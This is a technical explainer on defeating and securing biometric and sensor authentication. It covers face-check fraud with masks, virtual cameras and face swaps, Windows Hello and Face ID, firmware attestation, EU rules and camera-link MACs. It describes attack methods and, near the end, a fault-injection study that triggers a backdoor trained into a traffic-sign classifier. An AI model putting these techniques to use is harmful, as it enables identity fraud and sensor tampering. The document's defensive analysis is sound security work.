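In a *presentation attack*, someone shows a false face or object to a real camera, which records it accurately. Local government employees in Wenzhou, China, used printed masks of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). *ATLAS*, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a man who obtained forged driving licences that showed him in various wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims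 in California and received at least $3.4 million.

An *injection attack* inserts false data after the point of capture. The usual tool is a *virtual camera*, a program that other software treats as a camera but that supplies video from a file or another program. A mask or screen can be detected by its paper texture, reflections or flat surface. Injected video shows none of these signs because it never passes through the lens. In Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of CLR Labs explains that good liveness systems easily recognise a face on a screen, which motivates attackers to bypass the camera.

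An attacker can create the fake video during the check. In a live face swap, a real camera films the attacker while software replaces the face and passes the result to a virtual camera. The attacker can then follow the app's prompts to blink or turn.

### Crimes involving replaced video

The clearest criminal case in *ATLAS* targeted the face-recognition service of the Shanghai tax office. Two people bought identity details and high-resolution face photographs on an online black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with effects such as blinking, and submitted the videos using cheap phones with customised Android software and a virtual camera app. The service accepted the videos, and the pair used a shell company to send false invoices through the tax system.

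According to *ATLAS*, the scheme began in 2018 and brought in $77 million. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* gives 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, over less than two years, and says Shanghai authorities announced the prosecution of the pair. The prosecution is good evidence that the fraud happened, but the pair's profit is less certain because *ATLAS* does not explain how the $77 million was calculated. If it is the total on the false invoices, they may have kept much less.

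*The Living Dead*, a talk by Wang, Luo and Lau at the 2023 Black Hat security conference, mentions an earlier crime in which two young men defeated a local bank's face recognition and opened 76 fake accounts. The talk does not describe their method, so the case may not have involved a replaced camera feed.

They also list black-market prices: $5 for a photograph of an identity document with a good headshot, $300 for software and video lessons, and $250 for a phone with modified software. The first attempt would cost $555, but the software and phone are reusable, so the cost over 100 stolen identities falls to $10.50 each. A check that stops only people unwilling to spend a few hundred dollars is therefore weak protection for a bank account.

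*ATLAS* also classes ProKYC as an incident. The security company Cato reported this tool in October 2024. Its sellers offered criminals fake identity documents and matching selfie videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and similar services. The name refers to "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which financial companies use to confirm a client's identity. The record describes what a buyer could do with the tool but gives no count of completed frauds, so it is better evidence that such tools are offered for sale than that they have caused losses.

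### Exercises by researchers

Wang and colleagues studied 18 software kits that add face recognition to Android apps, and found insecure design or implementation in 11 of them. They assumed the attacker had complete control of the phone and a photograph of the victim. Financial apps were the main users of such kits, and most of those apps included an insecure kit. The results are from 2023, and suppliers may have fixed some of the flaws since.

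Many of the attacks did not need a convincing video. In the most common design, the phone performs the liveness check and a server then compares the faces. A modified phone can report that the check succeeded and send the victim's photograph. Some kits also let the phone set which movements were required and how strictly they were judged. Others protected the result of the check but did not tie it to the photograph, so an attacker could swap the photograph afterwards.

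A better deepfake detector would not fix these flaws, because the server may never receive the video. The server should choose the challenge, receive the video and judge it. If the phone must report a result, a message authentication code (MAC) should cover the result and photograph together, using a key that the phone's owner cannot access. Wang and colleagues explain that suppliers avoid full server checks because the phone must upload roughly a hundred times as many frames, and a customer who fails one movement may have to repeat the whole sequence.

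Apps often try to detect a hostile device in other ways, but two of the checks that Wang and colleagues considered had little effect against replaced camera feeds. An app can collect motion-sensor data to expose a simulated phone, but this fails if the attacker uses a real one. If the attacker has the original image file, a server that searches for signs of a photographed print won't find any.

iProov (2025) reports a more recent exercise. The company sells identity checks, so it benefits from concern about weak ones. Its red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used face-swapping software and an Android app that replaced the camera feed with another video stream, on a genuine phone whose operating system had not been unlocked. The team passed the liveness check of a financial services app and completed verification under a false identity. *ATLAS* dates the exercise to 2024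 and added it in November 2025.

The exercise shows that an attacker doesn't always need a modified phone. It doesn't show how often the attack works, because iProov doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many services it tried. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) describes the setting as a test environment, so no customer lost money.

iProov calls the *ATLAS* entry "independent, third-party validation", but the catalogue names iProov's own team as the attacker and does not mention a repeat of the test by MITRE. The company also stresses the weakness of *active* liveness checks, which ask the customer to move. According to *ATLAS*, the attack can evade *passive* checks too, which analyse the video without giving instructions. A buyer should not conclude from this case that switching to a passive check solves the problem.

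### A false camera on a Windows computer

Replaced video can also unlock someone else's computer. Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, can recognise its user with an infrared camera. *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* (Tsarfati, 2023) describes how researchers at the security company CyberArk got past it in 2021 with a custom USB device that imitated such a camera.

The device sent an infrared image of the user and colour images of the cartoon character SpongeBob. Windows ignored the colour images and unlocked the computer. The attack worked because Windows accepted whatever the camera sent, and the USB standard gave it no way to verify what kind of device had connected. CyberArk had no evidence that criminals had used the attack. An attacker also needed physical possession of the computer and an infrared image of its owner, which is much harder to get than an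 ordinary photograph.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on 13 July 2021. Its *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) explains that the update allows only trusted cameras. Windows automatically trusts the camera a new user enrols with, and existing users had to enter their PIN once after the update. Administrators can also forbid external cameras for face sign-in. The researcher told Threatpost, a security news site, that the bypass still worked if the user lifted the restrictions on external cameras.

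Enhanced Sign-in Security, a separate feature, protects more of the input path. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security* describes how the hypervisor, a layer of software beneath Windows, reserves memory that only isolated processes can read. The camera writes its images there, and an isolated program compares the faces. A malicious program elsewhere in Windows therefore cannot replace the images between the camera and the comparison program. Malicious camera firmware remains a risk because the firmware still supplies the images.

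The feature requires particular cameras and chipsets, and does not support external cameras. Microsoft enables it by default on its Copilot+ PCs, a category of recent computers for AI features, although some of these have no suitable sensor. Users can switch it off to sign in with an external camera. An assessor should therefore check the computer's Windows event log, which shows whether the face sensor runs in an isolated process.

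People may give up this protection for convenience. Logitech's *Use BRIO 4K webcam with Windows Hello* tells customers with Enhanced Sign-in Security to disable the virtualisation feature it depends on. The University of Michigan's *Unable to Use External Webcam or Fingerprint Reader for Windows Hello* instead advises people to use the built-in camera or another sign-in method, such as a PIN. The university's advice is safer because a PIN lets people sign in without disabling the camera protection.

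### The Face ID camera

According to Apple's platform security guide, the Face ID camera signs the infrared images and depth maps it records and sends them to the Secure Enclave, a separate protected processor that compares the faces. The camera also varies the order of the images and depth maps, and projects a pattern of infrared dots specific to the device. A recording from another camera should therefore fail even if it reaches the Secure Enclave.

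Microsoft's documentation describes a similar proof of identity for fingerprint readers, which use a certificate installed at the factory to set up a secure session. For cameras, it describes protected memory but no certificate. Judging by the companies' own descriptions, Apple's design gives stronger evidence of which camera produced the images.

Neither design removes the risk of presentation attacks. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 talk that reported a way to bypass Face ID with customised eyeglasses. A genuine camera would sign images of such glasses just as it signs any other image.

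Face ID also cannot show a bank who a new customer is, because it only checks whether a face matches one enrolled on that phone. It does not compare the person with a passport, and an attacker can enrol their own face on their own phone. Apps that check passports generally use the ordinary camera feed, without Face ID's signed path.

### What a verifier can ask of the phone

Windows Hello and Face ID protect a device for an owner who wants the protection to work. In a remote identity check, the attacker may own the device and could then turn off any protection an owner is allowed to change. The verifier must therefore consider who controls the evidence each check relies on.

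| Check | What it assumes about a modified phone | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Device attestation | The altered software cannot obtain a valid signature on a false report | A virtual camera on an unmodified phone, or hardware that replaces the camera signal |
| Virtual-camera detection | The phone reports its video source honestly, or the false source leaves traces that the server can find | Altered system software that hides the source |
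| Random movements | Nothing, if the server chooses and judges them | A live face swap |
| Random coloured light from the screen | Nothing, if the server chooses and judges it | Software that adds matching light to the false face |
| Motion-sensor comparison | The phone reports its real movements | False sensor data that matches the video |
| Camera fingerprint | The attacker cannot copy the camera's noise into the false video | A video with a copied noise pattern |

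Attestation, a signed report of the code a device is running, would be most useful against phones with customised Android software, like those in the Shanghai fraud. It might not have stopped iProov's team, because their phone's operating system was genuine. A bank that uses attestation should also check whether the report covers the source of the video.

*Virtual camera detection* (2025) presents a method to address that gap, covering prepared videos and live face swaps only if they arrive through virtual camera software. A device wired in place of the camera would be a different problem, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on using hardware to replace video.

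Random challenges work best against recordings. Suppose a server picks three movements in a row from a set of five, with repeats allowed. There are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible sequences, so a video prepared for one of them has a 0.8% chance of matching. If a flawed app lets the phone choose the sequence, that chance rises to 100%, because the attacker can choose the one in the video. An attacker using a live face swap doesn't need to guess the sequence, because they can follow the instructions as they appear.

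Phone movement offers another clue, because the small, irregular movements of a person holding a phone should match the way the picture shifts. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) introduced 375 motion recordings from 30 people who used a commercial identity check. The paper represents attacks with substitutes, such as a stationary phone or motion data shifted in time. These substitutes are useful for early research, but an attacker who controls the operating system could also falsify the motion data.

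Tiny differences between a camera's light-sensitive cells leave a faint noise pattern in its images, which can serve as a fingerprint. In *Addressing Deepfake Issue in Selfie banking through camera based authentication* (2025), deepfake videos passed a liveness check but failed a comparison with the expected camera's fingerprint. The liveness check, which the researchers wrote themselves, was easy to pass because it looked only for blinking and eye movements. To make the comparison, a bank needs a trustworthy earlier image from the same camera, which it rarely has for a new customer.

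For a low-value account, a server-controlled challenge combined with attestation may be enough. For a large loan or access to a tax system, the verifier should also require something a false video cannot supply, such as an in-person visit or confirmation through an existing account.

### Injection tests and error rates

The European standards body CEN sets out how to test systems that detect injected biometric data in CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024). This technical specification is provisional and initially valid for three years. In late 2026, after two years, CEN is due to ask its members whether the specification can become a full European Standard.

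The specification distinguishes the *injection method*, such as a virtual camera, from the *injection instrument*, the false face data. The distinction helps a buyer interpret test results, because a product may detect one popular virtual camera app yet accept the same deepfake from a modified phone. Another product may detect crude deepfakes however they are injected but miss good ones.

The Swedish standards institute (SIS) lists a 2026 version, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, approved on 16 February. Its scope includes tests of whether the system still accepts legitimate users, but excludes tests of presentation attacks and of cryptographic parts such as secure elements, the chips that store keys. A product could therefore pass even if it accepted a printed mask or protected its attestation keys poorly, so a buyer needs separate evidence on both.

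An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is also in development. According to Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way*, the project started from the text of CEN/TS 18099 and brought together experts in biometrics and information security. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), went out for comment in April 2025. A supplier that claims to meet the standard should state which draft or edition it means.

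The studies above do not give buyers an independent error rate. The researchers who proposed the virtual-camera, motion and fingerprint methods also tested them. Wang and colleagues counted flawed kits, not how often impersonation succeeds, and iProov described a success without giving the number of attempts. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) evaluates interactive liveness checks against live face swaps.

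A buyer needs an outside laboratory to measure at least the share of injected videos that the system accepts and the share of honest customers it rejects. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 use injected video. If its system misses 5% of the attacks and flags 1% of honest customers, it accepts 50 injected videos. It also flags 990 honest people alongside 950 attackers, so slightly more than half of all alarms are mistakes, and staff may start to dismiss the alarms.

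The risk also rises with the number of attempts the bank allows. At a 5% miss rate, an attacker with ten independent attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Limiting attempts per phone helps little if the attacker can make one phone look like many, so the bank should also limit attempts per identity document. The test report should state how many attempts each simulated attacker had, which injection methods the laboratory used and whether it modified the phones.

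## Checking firmware and drivers before trusting them

The builder of a delivery robot chooses its cameras and lidar, whereas a bank has to work with whatever phone its customer owns. The builder can therefore demand evidence about the sensors' code before buying them, and can check the code again every time the robot starts.

### Signed firmware and secure boot

To sign an update, the supplier computes a hash of the firmware file and uses a private key to produce a signature for that hash. The sensor holds the matching public key. When the update arrives, the sensor computes the hash again, uses the public key to check the signature against it, and installs the file only if the check succeeds.

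*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a device to verify an update's signature before it finishes installing it. The device can check the file in working memory, or write it to a spare region and switch to that region only if the signature is valid. The draft allows only an authorised person who physically handles the device to bypass the check, and that exception is risky for a camera on a public road.

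Schlarp's lamp checked firmware only during updates, so it ran his altered firmware once he had bypassed that check. *Secure boot* checks signatures every time a device starts. The root of trust checks the next program before running it, that program checks the kernel, and the kernel checks each driver.

The chain protects only the software it checks. In the fictional robot described earlier, that includes the camera driver, which runs in the kernel, but not the lidar driver. The lidar driver is an ordinary program whose signature the robot checks only at installation, so malware could alter it later and the robot would still start. Secure boot also accepts any correctly signed version, including an old one with a known flaw, and keeps no record of which version ran.

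### Measured boot

*Measured boot* keeps that record. Before a component starts, the program already running computes the component's hash and adds it to a *measurement register*, a protected memory location. Software cannot write a value of its choice there. It can only extend the register:

new value = hash(old value, hash of component)

Real registers commonly hold 256-bit values, but this example uses made-up two-digit ones. The register starts at 0, and hash(a, b) is the last two digits of 7a + b. The component hashes are 42 for the bootloader (the program that loads the kernel), 17 for the kernel and 58 for the camera driver.

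Bootloader: 7 × 0 + 42 = 42 → 42

Kernel: 7 × 42 + 17 = 311 → 11

Camera driver: 7 × 11 + 58 = 135 → 35

If someone alters the bootloader and its hash becomes 43, the register holds 43, then 18, and finally 84. Loading the driver before the kernel gives 81. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they load.

A malicious bootloader cannot erase its own measurement, because the root of trust recorded it before the bootloader ran. With the toy formula, the bootloader could still extend the register with a made-up number that brings the total back to 35. A secure hash function prevents this because finding an input that produces a chosen 256-bit output is computationally infeasible.

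### Remote attestation

Measured boot does not stop bad code from running, so something else has to read the register and act on the result. In remote attestation, a separate computer called the verifier does this.

The verifier sends the device a new random number, called a *challenge*. Protected hardware in the device signs the challenge together with the register's value, and the device returns the signature with a log of every component it measured. The signature shows which device produced the report, and the challenge shows that the report isn't a replay of an earlier one. The verifier then repeats the extend calculation with the hashes in the log. If malware has edited the log, the result won't match the signed value.

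Finally, the verifier looks up each hash in a list of approved versions. Checking components one by one keeps this list short. With five components and three approved versions of each, the register has 3⁵ = 243 legitimate final values, but the list needs only 15 hashes.

The list must come from a trustworthy source. If the robot's builder copies the hashes from the first lidar delivered and that unit contains an implant, the implant will pass a check against the list. NIST's guide SP 1800-34 describes a record of the device's attributes. The customer can verify the record's source, compare the record with the device on delivery, and repeat the comparison during use.

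The builder also has to decide what a robot should do after a failed check. If the robot ignores its lidar's data, it loses the sensor, so an attacker could strand the robot by corrupting one file. An ordinary update could strand a whole fleet if it reached the robots before the new hashes reached the verifier. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend attestation for sensors but warn about such brittle dependencies and added delay.

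### Protection, detection and recovery

NIST published the final version of Regenscheid's guideline, SP 800-193, in May 2018. According to NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018), the guideline covers protecting a platform against unauthorised changes, detecting any that occur and recovering from attacks. The 2017 draft applies these principles to individual devices, so it is useful for judging a single sensor. The table compares its main requirements with the fictional robot's lidar.

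| Principle | Main requirements in the 2017 draft | The fictional lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Signed updates only; no unauthorised return to a version with a known weakness | Checks signatures on updates; the inventory does not mention old versions |
| Detection | Integrity checks on firmware before it runs and on important settings before use | No check on firmware at the start; the calibration table's checksum has no key |
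| Recovery | A way to obtain and restore authentic firmware, even after a successful attack | A technician with a laptop |

A supplier's claim to follow SP 800-193 may cover only part of it. AMI, a firmware company, distinguishes three levels. A "Protected" platform may be unable to recover fully, a "Recoverable" one can detect and repair damage, and a "Resilient" one meets all the guidelines. A buyer should ask which level the supplier means and whether the claim covers the sensor or only the main computer.

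Regenscheid points out that restoring the firmware version the attacker exploited may allow the same attack again. Overwriting the firmware can also destroy the evidence, so he recommends keeping a copy of the attacked version where practical. For a sensor, that copy may be the only way to find out whether the code falsified data and for how long.

### Sensors without the main computer's checks

Hallyburton and Pajic write that an autonomous vehicle's main computer typically has a hardware root of trust and checks its software at every start, but the vehicle's sensors may lack both protections. In that case, the computer accepts sensor data without verifying what code produced it.

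The NIST draft allows one device to rely on another for these checks. This suits a sensor such as Raspberry Pi's AI Camera, which receives its firmware from the host, because the host can verify the file before sending it. A lidar that stores its own firmware is harder to check, because malicious firmware can return a clean copy when the host requests one. The lidar therefore needs a component that the malware cannot control.

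Hallyburton and Pajic cite two research systems for attesting small devices, VRASED and RealSWATT, but tested neither. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*, present VRASED, which puts a short attestation program and a secret key in permanent memory. When a challenge arrives, the program computes:

response = HMAC(KDF(K, challenge), M)

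K is the secret key, and M is the memory content being checked. KDF derives a one-time key from K and the challenge, and HMAC is a standard way to compute a message authentication code (MAC). A verifier that has K and the correct memory content can calculate the expected response.

An added circuit monitors the processor and resets it if any code breaks a set of rules. One rule protects the key:

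G: { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }

G means "at all times". PC is the address of the current instruction, and CR is the region that holds the attestation program. R_en indicates that the processor is reading memory, D_addr is the address it is reading, and KR is the region that holds the key. The formula means that the device resets if any code other than the attestation program tries to read the key.

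The researchers used a *model checker*, a program that examines every reachable state of a design, to verify ten such rules for the circuit. Checking them together took 0.28 seconds. They then proved that these rules and the properties of the attestation program together give a correct and secure measurement. They also found that malware could compromise the key in SMART, an earlier design, during the short interval between the command to disable interrupts and its taking effect.

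The proof assumes that the processor and compiler work as specified and that nobody physically tampers with the chip. It shows that the response reflects the tested memory at the time of the check. The check will miss malware that moves outside the tested region, so that region must include every place from which the device can run code.

VRASED has low overhead on the simple 16-bit microcontroller the researchers used. It added 193 logic cells (6.3%) and needed about 4.5 kB of permanent memory and 2.3 kB of working memory. Checking 4 kB of memory at 8 MHz took 0.45 seconds.

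The time this check takes is a problem for a working sensor. During the check, an interrupt resets the device, and so does a direct memory transfer that bypasses the processor. If the same processor handled the sensor data, a camera running at 30 frames a second would lose 13 or 14 frames, and a lidar turning ten times a second would lose four or five scans. The time grows in proportion to the firmware's size, so checking 1 MB at the test chip's speed would take almost two minutes. Sensor processors are often much faster, but these delays are a reason to run checks at startup or while the robot is parked.

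Frequent attestation requests could disable a sensor. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes VRASED's optional defence, in which each request includes a MAC and a challenge higher than the last one accepted. An attacker without the key cannot forge a request or reuse an old one.

VRASED could probably run on a small controller in a newly designed sensor, but it requires changes to the chip, so an owner cannot add it to an existing lidar. RealSWATT, published in 2021, needs no special hardware. Like other software-based methods, it relies on timing. The device must compute a checksum of its memory within a strict time limit, and malware that tries to hide needs extra time. RealSWATT runs this computation on a separate processor core so that the device's main task can still meet its deadlines. Its main drawback is that it takes up that core, and it provides no hardware-protected key.

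De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues warn that software-based attestation is unreliable when network delays vary, or when a faster device can compute the answer for the compromised one. *ASSURED* (2018) also describes it as unsuitable for use over the internet. Both papers predate RealSWATT, which was designed for ordinary Wi-Fi networks. A lidar connected to its computer by a single cable should have steadier delays than a device on Wi-Fi or the internet, so a sensor with a spare processor core might be able to use RealSWATT. A device hidden on the cable could still help the malware answer in time.

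### Malicious code with a valid signature

Neither secure boot nor attestation protects against an implant that the supplier has signed and the verifier has approved. In the Keenadu case, tablet makers' signed updates delivered the malicious code. Someone who stole a supplier's signing key could also sign malicious updates.

Several measures reduce this risk, but most do little for the other weaknesses in sensor firmware.

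| Measure | Sensor without its own checks | Signed malicious code | Settings outside the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source audit | Can show which checks are missing | Can find the code if the auditor receives all the source | Can show which settings the firmware accepts without a check |
| Reproducible builds | No effect | Reveal code added during the build, but not code already in the source | No effect |
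| Component list | Shows what needs checking | Helps find known flaws; unlikely to name an implant | Helps only if it includes settings files |
| Separated signing keys | No effect | Make one stolen key or one dishonest employee insufficient | Help if settings also need signatures |
| Rollback protection | Works only if the sensor or its host enforces it | Blocks old flawed versions, but not new malicious ones | Can block an outdated signed settings file |
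| Uptane | Needs the sensor or its host to verify updates | Limits what an attacker on the update server can install | Covers settings sent as updates, but not a technician's edits |

A source audit works best together with *reproducible builds*, which let independent parties compile the same source and get identical files. The audit examines the source, and matching files show that the signed firmware came from it. If an attacker adds code on the supplier's build server, the supplier's file will differ from an independently built one. Only the audit can find malicious code that was already in the source, because the files will still match. Hallyburton and Pajic note that malicious code inside signal-processing firmware is hard to distinguish from legitimate code, so an auditor needs to understand how the sensor works.

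Suppliers of closed firmware rarely give customers the source. A buyer can ask for an outside laboratory to audit the source under a confidentiality agreement and compile the firmware from it. A component list is easier to get but is weaker evidence, because it depends on the supplier's honesty and knowledge. The Slovak investigators found that the measurement software in their traffic camera differed from what its documents declared.

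Separating signing keys means that firmware needs signatures from two people or organisations, such as the lidar maker and the robot builder, before release. This protects against theft of one key. It offers little protection against a malicious supplier if the builder signs every file without testing it. The sensor must also be able to replace a stolen key. Regenscheid notes that an updatable key store allows this but may be more vulnerable to tampering.

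Rollback protection can also hinder a repair. Suppose version 8 of a lidar's firmware is clean and version 9 contains an implant. A sensor that rejects every older version cannot return to version 8, so the supplier must release the clean code as version 10 or authorise an exception.

Uptane, an update system designed for vehicles, separates approving firmware from choosing which vehicles receive it. One repository holds information about approved files, signed with keys that the manufacturer can keep offline. A second lists the files each vehicle should install, signed with keys on a connected server. A component that performs full verification installs a file only if its details match in both repositories. An attacker who controls only the connected server can delay updates or misdirect genuine ones, but cannot add a malicious file.

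Simple components can use partial verification, which checks only the connected server's instructions and so doesn't provide this protection. A sensor with little computing power might use only partial verification unless the main computer does the full check for it. Uptane also can't detect an implant in a file that the lidar maker has properly signed.

*CASU* (2022) uses VRASED to check updates on very small controllers. The controller computes a MAC over the new software and compares it with a token in the update request. This reuses code already on the device, but the token depends on a shared secret. Someone who steals that secret from the update server can authorise malicious software, whereas the public key that a device uses to check signatures cannot be used to sign software.

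### Settings outside the signature

A firmware's signature often doesn't cover calibration tables and other settings. Regenscheid's draft treats settings as *critical data* if they must be valid for the device to operate or stay secure. The draft requires changes to these settings to go through a defined interface, with an administrator's approval and a check that the new values are well formed, for example within an allowed range.

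Those checks are too weak for calibration. The earlier one-degree change to the lidar's mounting angle would fall well within any sensible range. Regenscheid acknowledges that malicious software may be able to make well-formed but incorrect changes through the proper interface. The draft makes cryptographic authentication of settings optional. An administrator's approval also provides little assurance in the fictional robot, because all technicians share a password.

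A stronger design would sign each calibration table together with the sensor's serial number and a version number. The serial number prevents someone from installing another unit's table, and the version number from reinstalling an old one. The sensor would check the signature whenever it starts, and measured boot would record the table's hash. Because calibration differs between units, the verifier would need a separate approved hash for each sensor.

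A dishonest technician with access to the signing tool could still sign a false table. The builder can reduce this risk by requiring a second person to approve large changes and by measuring a target at a known position after each visit.

### Why tests miss dormant code

If the supplier provides only a finished firmware file, a buyer may try to expose an implant by feeding the sensor many inputs. Suppose, with invented values, that an implant activates when it receives four symbols in the right order, and each symbol can take 16 values. One random sequence matches with probability:

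1 / 16⁴ = 1 / 65,536

A tester who knows the format and tries ten random sequences a second has a 50% chance of finding the trigger in about 76 minutes. With 16 symbols, the probability per attempt is:

1 / 16¹⁶ ≈ 5 / 10²⁰

At the same rate, the average search would take about 58 billion years. The attacker has made the trigger only four times as long.

The calculation understates the difficulty of finding the trigger because it assumes the tester knows that the trigger consists of light pulses with 16 possible values. A tester would rarely know that a trigger exists at all. A sensor can pass thousands of hours of ordinary performance tests without once running the malicious part of its code.

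A short trigger can also occur by accident. If background light produced ten random four-symbol sequences a second, the hypothetical implant would activate about once every 1.8 hours. Real light is not uniformly random, but the lidar implant that Hallyburton and Pajic tested did occasionally activate by accident outdoors. A longer trigger would occur by accident less often and be harder to discover by chance.

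A better test looks for code that never runs during a long trial. If the supplier provides suitable tools, the tester can record which instructions the firmware executes and then examine the rest. Much of the unused code will be legitimate, such as handlers for rare faults, but reviewing it is far more practical than trying to guess a long trigger.

### Legal duties for sensor firmware

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the Act covers hardware and software products that connect directly or indirectly to another device or network. A webcam or separately sold lidar would normally qualify.

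Manufacturers must now report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* lists further reporting windows of 72 hours and 14 days. Under Article 14, an incident is severe if it could lead to malicious code in a product, so a break-in at a lidar maker's build server could require a report before any sensor malfunctions.

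ENISA, the EU agency that runs the reporting system, says in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* that manufacturers must report now and that organisations supporting open-source software will have to later. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that "all entities" must report, which is too broad. A company that only operates delivery robots is not responsible for these reports, but it should tell the manufacturer what it finds.

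The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. However, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the duty depends on what the manufacturer knows and does not require a search through old products. A lidar maker that has never noticed a dormant implant therefore does not have to report it.

Most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including the requirement for a component list. The European Commission's guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities enforcing the rules to consult it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026*, 2026).

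The EU Cyber Resilience Act excludes systems delivered in type-approved motor vehicles, which fall under United Nations rules on vehicle cybersecurity and software updates. According to Mondaq's *Exclusions and Transitional Scope Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act*, these systems remain covered when sold separately. The same lidar firmware could therefore fall under different rules in a new car and in a delivery robot.

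Car makers often use ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cybersecurity engineering, to help meet the vehicle rules. It requires them to analyse threats, manage risks throughout a vehicle's life and agree on responsibilities with suppliers. It is not a law and does not prescribe a particular technology such as secure boot. Hallyburton and Pajic criticise its reliance on suppliers' own certification, which means a lidar may receive little independent review once it is part of a vehicle. A car maker that wants signed calibration tables or attestation from its lidar should require them in the supply contract.

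## Authenticating the sensor and its data link

An attacker can tamper with the connection between a camera and its computer even when both run approved firmware, because secure boot checks the code at each end but not the signal on the cable.

### Why an ordinary link accepts a false camera

In standard CSI-2, the camera never has to identify itself, so any device that produces a correctly formatted signal can take its place. *Signing Right Away* points out that shops openly sell HDMI-to-CSI-2 adapters, which turn a computer's video output into such a signal. An attacker using one needs physical access to the circuit board the camera plugs into. That access is easy to get for someone cheating an identity check with their own phone, but much harder for a stranger trying to tamper with a locked delivery robot.

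Some cars connect their cameras by Ethernet, which several devices can share, so an attacker may not need to touch the camera or its cable. *Hacking Automotive Ethernet Cameras*, by the car-security company PlaxidityX, describes a test on a rear-view camera that car makers were using at the time. The attack required control of another unit on the same network. The receiver accepted any video packet that carried the camera's hardware address, which other devices can copy, and the camera accepted commands from any sender. The researchers stopped the live video and substituted a recording.

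The receiver in this test was a virtual machine standing in for a car's driver-assistance computer, so a real car might check the video more carefully. The unprotected commands are stronger evidence because that weakness was in the camera itself. PlaxidityX suggests, among other measures, that the camera check the sender's network addresses. That check would help little against a compromised unit that can copy those addresses too.

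An attacker can also alter the data while the genuine camera stays connected. Oyama, Okura and colleagues (2023) did this in *Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks Triggered by Fault Injection Attack*, using physical access to a Raspberry Pi's camera link. They added a small mark to one corner of each image, which activated a backdoor they had trained into a traffic-sign classifier. The classifier then classified 91% of 420 test images as 120 km/h speed-limit signs. (The paper's abstract gives 83%, apparently because it swaps this figure with the accuracy on unaltered images.) When they printed the mark on the pictures instead, only 11% of attempts succeeded, because the mark's position varied from photograph to photograph.

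The attack works only on a model that someone has already backdoored, but its lesson for link security applies more broadly. Checking the camera's identity at startup would not have revealed the tampering, because the right camera was connected throughout.

### Why a checksum is not enough

Suppose a camera sends a row of three pixels, 10, 20 and 30, followed by their sum, 60. If electrical noise changes the 20 to 80, the pixels add up to 120 and the receiver rejects the row. An attacker who makes the same change also replaces the 60 with 120. A cyclic redundancy check uses a better formula, but an attacker can recompute it too.

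A message authentication code (MAC) adds secret numbers to the calculation. In this toy version, the camera and the receiver share a secret multiplier, 7, and a secret mask, 12. The tag is the remainder after division by 101:

Original row: 10 × 7³ + 20 × 7² + 30 × 7 + 12 = 4,632 → 87

Altered row: 10 × 7³ + 80 × 7² + 30 × 7 + 12 = 7,572 → 98

The attacker can see the pixels and the tag 87 but doesn't know the 7 or the 12, so they have to guess the new tag, with about a 1 in 100 chance of being right. AES-GMAC, a standard algorithm, follows the same pattern with 128-bit numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. A random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

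Every message must have a different mask. If two frames shared a mask, an attacker could subtract one tag from the other to cancel the mask and learn information about the multiplier. AES-GMAC produces each mask by encrypting a number that must never repeat under the same key.

### From proof of identity to frame tags

The defence starts when the camera powers up and the host sends it a random challenge. The sensor signs the challenge with a private key installed at the factory, and the host checks the signature against a certificate from the sensor's maker. An HDMI adapter fails this check because it has no such key. Counterfeit replacement parts also fail, and these can be dangerous even without an attack because their image quality may be worse.

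An attacker on the cable could let the genuine sensor answer the challenge and then substitute the frames. To prevent this, the two ends agree on a *session key*, a secret that lasts until the connection ends. In a common method, both start from two public numbers, here 3 and 17. The sensor picks a secret, 6, and sends the remainder of 3⁶ divided by 17, which is 15. The host picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

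Sensor: 11⁶ = 1,771,561 → 8

Host: 15⁷ = 170,859,375 → 8

Both ends now share the number 8 without sending it. With numbers hundreds of digits long, someone who reads both messages cannot in practice work out the shared number. The sensor also signs the exchanged numbers. Otherwise, an attacker in the middle could agree on one key with the sensor and another with the host.

From then on, the sensor computes a tag for every frame:

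tag = MAC(K, counter ‖ header ‖ pixels)

K is the session key, and ‖ means joining items end to end. The header describes the data, for example its format and which stream it belongs to. If the tag didn't cover the header and two cameras shared a key, an attacker could pass off the left camera's picture as the right camera's.

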